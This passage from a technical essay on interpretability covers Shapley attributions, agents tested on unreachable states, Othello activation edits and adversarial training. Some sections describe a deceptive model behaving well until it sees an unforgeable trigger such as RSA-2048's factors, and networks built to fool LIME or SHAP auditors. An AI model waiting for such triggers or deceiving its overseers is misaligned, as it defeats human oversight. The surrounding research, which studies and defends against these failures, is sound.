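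### Shapley values over states that occur

One way to avoid these problems is to change how an attribution method fills in missing features. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a theory of how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

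$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

which is the average change in expected output from learning feature $i$, over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

The result depends on how one defines $v(S)$ for the features that are not in $S$, written $\bar S$. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compare two definitions:

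$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big]$$

The off-manifold version takes the missing features from a random case, whether or not they fit the known ones. The on-manifold version averages over real cases that share the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

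The agent spends 60% of its time at (0, 0), 30% at (1, 0) and 10% at (1, 1), so each key-and-door neuron has an average activation of −0.2. The Shapley values that explain the activation of 1 at (1, 1) must therefore add up to 1.2.

| Calculation | Credit for the key | Credit for the open door |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold, neuron $a$ | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Off-manifold, neuron $b$ | 0 | 1.20 |
| On-manifold, either neuron | −0.15 | 1.35 |

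The off-manifold calculation for $a$ includes the expected activation when only the open door is known. This is 1.6, although no reachable state has an activation above 1. The calculation gets 1.6 by drawing the key at random, which produces an open door without a key 60% of the time.

Frye and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further, penalizing any change in output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people, but its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks. Presumably the new network relied on other features that carry much of the same information.

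Another experiment tested explanations against a known answer. It used generated cases with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise, and outliers made by moving the first five features to the opposite value. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore rank those five highest. Off-manifold values got this wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while on-manifold values made far fewer errors. The off-manifold errors arose because mixing features from different cases itself created outliers.

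The on-manifold average is harder to compute, because few real cases share exactly the same known features. Frye and colleagues train either a generator to fill in the missing features or a second network to predict the average directly. The second network was more accurate on all four datasets, but it must be retrained for each model.

### Shapley values for agents

For an agent, the natural source of real cases is its own experience. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier studies had applied the SHAP software directly to policies and value estimates, and so had treated the parts of a state as independent. Their alternative weights each state $s'$ by how often the agent visits it. If the agent can observe only the features $C$ of state $s$, its policy becomes

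$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

where $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following its policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given those features. Beechey and colleagues then let the agent act with this reduced policy and measure how much reward it loses. The Shapley values divide that loss among the features.

Explaining an agent's value estimate can mislead even when every state is reachable. In one small grid, moving north is best everywhere, and its value is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. The expected value is 8.5 when the agent's position is unknown, and learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8. The row therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5, although knowing it changes neither the agent's actions nor its performance. Under the method of Beechey and colleagues, the row's contribution to performance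 is zero.

A second grid shows why the weighting matters. The agent should go east in one square and north in all the others. It can choose correctly in that one square from the horizontal coordinate alone, because it never visits the other square with the same coordinate. A calculation that gave the unvisited square some weight would give the horizontal coordinate less credit. But if a person took over and left the agent in the unvisited square, the explanation would no longer apply, because it covers only states the agent reaches by following its own policy.

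These examples use exact calculations in small worlds. The largest, a version of Minesweeper, has about 175,000 states. Larger problems require estimating the state probabilities for every possible set of known features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces a faster approximation that can also learn from off-policy data. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) extends the approach to explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately.

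### Credit for variables the network does not use

On-manifold values can also mislead, by giving credit to a feature the network doesn't use. Suppose a caretaker sometimes leaves the door open, so the agent spends 59% of its time at (0, 0), 1% at (0, 1), 30% at (1, 0) and 10% at (1, 1). A neuron with activation $d$ responds only to the door. At (1, 1), its on-manifold Shapley values are 0.82 for the door and 0.07 for the key. The key gets credit because an agent with the key is more likely to be at an open door. The off-manifold value for the key is zero, because the activation doesn't depend on the key.

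Critics regard this as a confusion of correlation with cause. The subtitle of *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) calls the matter "A causal problem". On this view, an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone, and the off-manifold average does that. Chen and colleagues (2020) put the choice in the title of a paper, *True to the model or true to the data?*

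Frye and colleagues accept part of this description. They write that on-manifold values represent a model's dependence on the information in each feature, not its "algebraic dependence". In one test, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the on-manifold values of a single model trained on all ten. This supports using the values to learn which features predict the outcome, but it confirms the critics' point that the values partly describe the data.

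Whether the criticism succeeds depends on which states can occur. With the caretaker, both (0, 1) and (1, 1) are reachable, and the neuron's activation is 1 in each. Comparing them shows that the key has no effect, so the 0.07 is misleading if we take it to describe what the neuron uses. Without the caretaker, the formulas $d$ and $kd$ agree in every reachable state, though only $kd$ contains the key. Nothing the agent does could then show which is right, so "the neuron ignores the key" is a statement about the network's weights.

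The same test applies when there is a practical reason to study a single input. An engineer may want to know what an agent would do if its speed sensor failed and reported a wrong number. Such a failure can produce a wrong speed in an otherwise normal scene, so that combination is reachable and averaging over it is legitimate.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which separates a feature's direct effects from its indirect ones by using knowledge of how the features cause one another. The key would have no direct effect on the neuron that responds to the door, but it would have an indirect one because the agent usually needs the key to open the door. This approach requires a causal model of the environment, which a researcher may have for a game but often lacks elsewhere.

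*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* proposes two conditions for an attribution method. It should depend only on how the model behaves on data that can occur, and it should give no credit to a variable that adds nothing once the others are known. None of the eight methods tested, four of them based on gradients, gave the right answer for all three of the paper's example models. On-manifold Shapley values meet the first condition but not the second, as the caretaker example shows. Comparing reachable states that differ in one feature meets both, when such states exist.

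### When to expect a misleading explanation

The risk is highest when the inputs tightly constrain one another, because changing them separately creates mostly impossible combinations. In one of Frye and colleagues' datasets, seven of the eight features are weights and lengths of the same abalone, a shellfish, and the on-manifold and off-manifold values differed drastically. Game frames have even more fixed structure. A researcher who knows the game's rules can count how many of a method's queries break them. When the features vary independently, the combinations can occur and this source of error disappears.

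A score far above any in the recordings is another warning sign. The silent units that Geirhos and colleagues added to a network affect only activations beyond the natural range, and an untampered network has not been trained in that range either.

To deceive an auditor deliberately, someone must control the network and know something about how the auditor will examine it, but they do not need to know the exact settings. Slack and colleagues found that changing how LIME defines a nearby case, or how many reference cases SHAP uses, did not weaken their attacks. But classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor gains more from using a different kind of method than from adjusting the same one.

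Claims that a network ignores a feature need particular care. The network's off-manifold score for sex was zero even though its predictions were nearly the same as before, so the score could not show that the network treated men and women alike. For an agent, the safer test is to compare its actions in reachable states that differ in the feature, or to put it in an environment where ignoring the feature would have visible consequences. Rupprecht and colleagues used the second method when they moved their driving agent to streets with careless pedestrians.

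## When impossible inputs still reveal something true

The impossible state (0, 1), an open door and no key, is a poor guide to how the key-and-door agent behaves, but it is the only state that shows whether the network contains neuron $a = 2d - k$ or neuron $b = 2kd - k$. A researcher needs to know which neuron it has to find out what the network has learned, or if someone may later change the building.

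### Breaking a correlation

Any activation that depends only on the key and the door has the form $c_0 + c_1 k + c_2 d + c_3 kd$, with four unknown coefficients. The three reachable states give only three equations. Since the activations there are 0, −1 and 1, we know that $c_0 = 0$, $c_1 = -1$ and $c_2 + c_3 = 2$. However long we watch the agent, we can't tell how much of that 2 comes from the door alone and how much from the door and key together. The activation at the unreachable state (0, 1) is $c_0 + c_2$, so measuring it gives us $c_2$ and therefore $c_3$.

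Off-policy states often can't isolate the cause of a drop in performance. Witty and colleagues point out that these states tend to differ from the agent's usual ones in several ways at once. After ten random moves in a game, the player and the enemies may all be in new positions, and any of these differences could explain the drop. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, and in many games no legal sequence of moves does that.

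### Editing the game of Amidar

In the Atari game Amidar, the player walks along a grid of line segments, earns points the first time they cross each segment, and loses if they touch any of the five enemies. Every game starts the same way, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version, Intervenidar, which lets an experimenter edit the board before play begins. They trained a deep Q-network, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, on the unedited game for about 50 million actions. They then tested it with five kinds of change.

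| Change before play | Reward of an agent trained with that change, relative to the original agent |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment at a random place | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player at a random free place, away from enemies | 90% |

The original agent did worst with filled segments and new starting positions. It mostly stood still, and episodes often ended before it had crossed one segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although the agent was closer to finishing the level. Agents trained with these two changes did well, so the altered games were still playable. The 14% for removed enemies is puzzling, since fewer enemies should make the game easier, and it makes that benchmark unreliable.

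The agent also misjudged how well it would do. The team compared its value estimate $\hat v(s)$ with the value $v_\pi(s)$ it achieved from the same state. In the unedited game, the difference $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$ was small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent consistently overestimated its value, most of all where it earned least. Part of this link is arithmetic, because standing still lowers $v_\pi(s)$ and so increases the error even if the estimate stays the same. Still, the estimates did not indicate that the agent was about to fail.

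An agent can score well by learning one route if the game always starts the same way, and these results fit that explanation. The effect of more varied training fits it too. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the original agent in all five altered games and when it took over from a human player. When one enemy was displaced, it scored close to the agent trained on that change.

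The agent trained from more varied starts had not necessarily learned better visual features, though. When the team froze each agent's visual layers and retrained the rest on a game in which the enemies followed a different rule, the advantage from varied starts did not consistently carry over.

The original agent plays ordinary Amidar well, and we should still expect it to. But these results count against the claim that it does so because it has learned, in general, that unfilled segments earn points.

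### Othello boards that no game produces

The language model trained on Othello moves raises a similar question about memory and rules, but in *Emergent World Representations* the researchers edited the network's activations instead of the game. They first trained a probe, a small network that predicts the state of the board from the activations. For each test, they picked one square and used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe predicted a different state for that square. They repeated the edit at five successive layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board from information the edit had not changed.

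They then took the model's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Every illegal move in this list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. The average of 0.06 errors on unreachable boards therefore means at most 3% of those boards had an illegal move in the list. For reachable boards, which averaged 0.12 errors, the limit is 6%.

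A model that had memorized which moves go with which board would have no stored answer for an unreachable board, so the result is good evidence against that kind of memorization. It is weaker evidence for a single general rule, because a large collection of local rules could also pass the test. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of squares that run through it, and after a change to one disc, most or perhaps all of those lines could still occur in some real game.

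Later work simplified and limited the claim about an internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Using this encoding, they could change a disc by adding a fixed vector at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

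Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors. They suspect that the model has several circuits for the same task. If so, the edits show that the board can control the predictions, but the predictions may not always depend on it.

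Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the edits in models trained on more than one set of rules and finds that a probe for one set can steer the board for another.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports a less favourable result. It tests whether a model predicts the same next moves after different openings that lead to the same board, and a model trained on real games failed for most pairs of openings. All of these openings are legal, so ordinary inputs revealed a flaw that a successful edit could have led researchers to miss. This doesn't conflict with the result from Nanda and colleagues, because they studied a different model, trained on random legal games.

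### Right answers by the wrong route

Editing activations is also risky, because an edit may produce the expected answer through a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Edits can easily leave the natural range. Copying the value of $d$ from (1, 1) into (0, 0), for example, combines two real states into the impossible state (0, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates between natural activations eventually produces an unnatural one, unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes.

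An edit that creates an unnatural state is harmless for many claims if the rest of the network ignores the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues call the edit pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether that pathway matters depends on the claim. If it produces the right answer, we can still claim that the edit controls the output, but not that the model normally gets its answer this way.

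To test whether researchers can detect the problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which edits relied on them. Among edits that gave the expected answer, the distance between the edited activation and its nearest natural neighbour was a poor predictor of whether the edit used a planted pathway. On a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than chance in all four models, because edits that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that didn't.

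Their own test looks further along the network. It reruns the model while holding later neurons within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{margin before} - \text{margin after}\big)}{\text{typical natural margin}}$$

This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

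In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only with a method that Liu and Chen had barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. So the problem may be uncommon with ordinary methods, although the check doesn't detect unnatural combinations. The Othello error counts can't rule out the problem either, because an edit that worked through a hidden pathway would score just as well.

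### Preparing for a changed world

Neurons $a$ and $b$ lead to the same actions and rewards during training, so which one the key-and-door agent ends up with depends on things like its architecture and initial weights. If a caretaker later starts leaving the door open, (0, 1) becomes an ordinary state, and two agents with identical records may behave differently. Testing them at (0, 1) beforehand is the only way to learn this in advance from their behaviour.

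Only some impossible states are worth testing this way. Witty and colleagues recommend matching the type and size of each edit to how the environment is likely to vary after release. For the driving agent that ran over distracted pedestrians, that would have meant adding people who step out without looking.

Unreachable states have another advantage for an outside evaluator who has the environment but no record of the training. Good performance on an off-policy state could be memory, because the agent may have visited that state during training. The evaluator can rule out an earlier visit to an unreachable state, provided that they know the true training environment.

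### Training against failures nobody can produce

Sometimes the aim is to make sure that a model never does something terrible, even in situations that nobody has foreseen. Good behaviour in training gives limited assurance. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in $n$ independent training episodes and will face $m$ more of the same kind. If we start out treating every rate of acceptable behaviour as equally likely, the chance of at least one failure is

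$$1 - \int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n}\,p^{m}\,dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

which is about one half when $m = n$. Evan Hubinger makes this kind of calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a proposal that builds on work by Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher.

In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well on them. A deceptive model could get around this by waiting for an input the searcher cannot produce. Christiano's example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the factors, but checking them would take only one multiplication, so a model could behave well until it saw them and misbehave from then on.

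Christiano therefore suggested letting the searcher describe an input without producing it. One such description, or pseudo-input, is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then examines the model and judges whether it would misbehave on inputs that fit the description. The method has two competing requirements. If the model would misbehave on some input, the searcher must be able to find a description that reveals the misbehavior. But a good model must be able to pass the overseer's check for every permitted description, which rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes this model do harm".

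Hubinger replaces this ban with a weighting. Let $\alpha$ be a description. The penalty uses the approximation

$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{bad} \mid \alpha)$$

where all the probabilities refer to inputs the model will meet in deployment. Each product is the chance that the description fits and the model misbehaves, so it can't exceed the total chance of misbehaviour. If the caretaker leaves the door open in 1% of episodes and the agent misbehaves in half of those, "open door, no key" scores 0.005. A description of something that never happens scores zero.

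The weighting reduces false alarms only if the overseer judges the probabilities well. For some descriptions, nobody knows whether any input fits them. The overseer also has to predict behaviour on inputs it cannot generate, so it must read the model's internals correctly even when the model may be trying to deceive it. Hubinger treats this as an open problem.

Latent adversarial training is a more practical relative of this idea. The attack changes the model's internal activations, so it needs no input that would produce them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective for one version:

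$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| < 6}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model, $y$ is a harmless reply and $\tilde y$ a harmful one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when a reply is improbable. The inner search looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to undo that effect. In this version, the search takes 16 gradient steps and can alter activations at four places in the model.

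The size of $\delta$ must be limited because a large enough change could turn the activations for one prompt into those for another, and no model could then give both prompts their proper replies. But this limit doesn't restrict the search to activations that some prompt can cause, so some of the failures the search finds will be false alarms. Correcting them uses up training and may damage useful behaviour, though a researcher who cares mostly about the worst case may accept these drawbacks.

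Researchers still use and refine the method. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to personality statements, using perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes it more efficient by training far fewer parameters.

### Does practice on unrealistic attacks help against real ones?

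Training a model against impossible inputs is worthwhile only if it also protects the model against possible ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, using text classifiers, detectors of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) and detectors of Windows malware. They hardened each model with unrealistic or realistic examples, then attacked it with realistic ones. The table gives the share of attacks that the model still classified correctly.

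| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Training on misspellings gave partial protection against the synonym attack. For botnet detection, training on ordinary gradient attacks gave complete protection, although none of the examples obeyed the rules of network traffic. For malware detection, training on gradient attacks gave almost no protection.

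The malware figure comes with a caveat. The detector was a random forest, which supplies no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the gradient attack on a separate neural network. But a genetic search, which needs no gradients, did not help either, even in a version that produced only examples satisfying all the constraints the team had written down. The detector hardened with those examples still caught only 75.8% of the real attacks.

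Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by how similar the two kinds of attack are. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes each attack made, which is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks also made their largest change to the same number, the bytes sent from port 443. Direction alone does not explain the text results, because misspellings missed much of the wider range of the model's internal space that the synonym attacks covered. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples did not help with text or malware.

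This explanation is based on only three domains, and a researcher can measure the similarity only if they already have some realistic attacks. Those can be slow to make. One malware example took 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for a gradient attack. A sensible compromise is to make a small set of realistic examples, use it to test whether the faster examples protect the model, and stop using the faster ones if a small batch of them has no effect. For latent adversarial training, the equivalent is to attack the hardened model with real prompts.

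### Matching the claim to the inputs

An input can support a claim directly only if it is one of the situations the claim is about.

| Kind of claim | Inputs that can support it | Key-and-door example |
|---|---|---|
| What the network computes | Any input, including impossible ones | Neuron $a$ gives 2 at (0, 1) and neuron $b$ gives 0 |
| What the agent would do if something changed | States and histories that the change would make reachable | What the agent does once a caretaker leaves the door open |
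| What the agent will do | Histories it produces itself in the environment of use, weighted by how often they occur | The door neuron is at 0 for 60% of the time |

A proof that something never happens for any input also covers every state the agent can reach, so worst-case methods can consider impossible inputs without making their proofs invalid for reachable ones.

A finding that something can happen also holds for any wider set of inputs, but not necessarily for a narrower one. A failure in ordinary play is also a failure among reachable states, but a failure at an impossible input may never occur in play. The Go positions with added stones show that a program's judgement can go wrong, but not that this happens in the program's own games. A frequency measured on one set of inputs can't be assumed to hold for either a wider or a narrower set. For example, a gibberish prompt can help name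 a language model's feature, but it can't show how often the feature is active in ordinary text.
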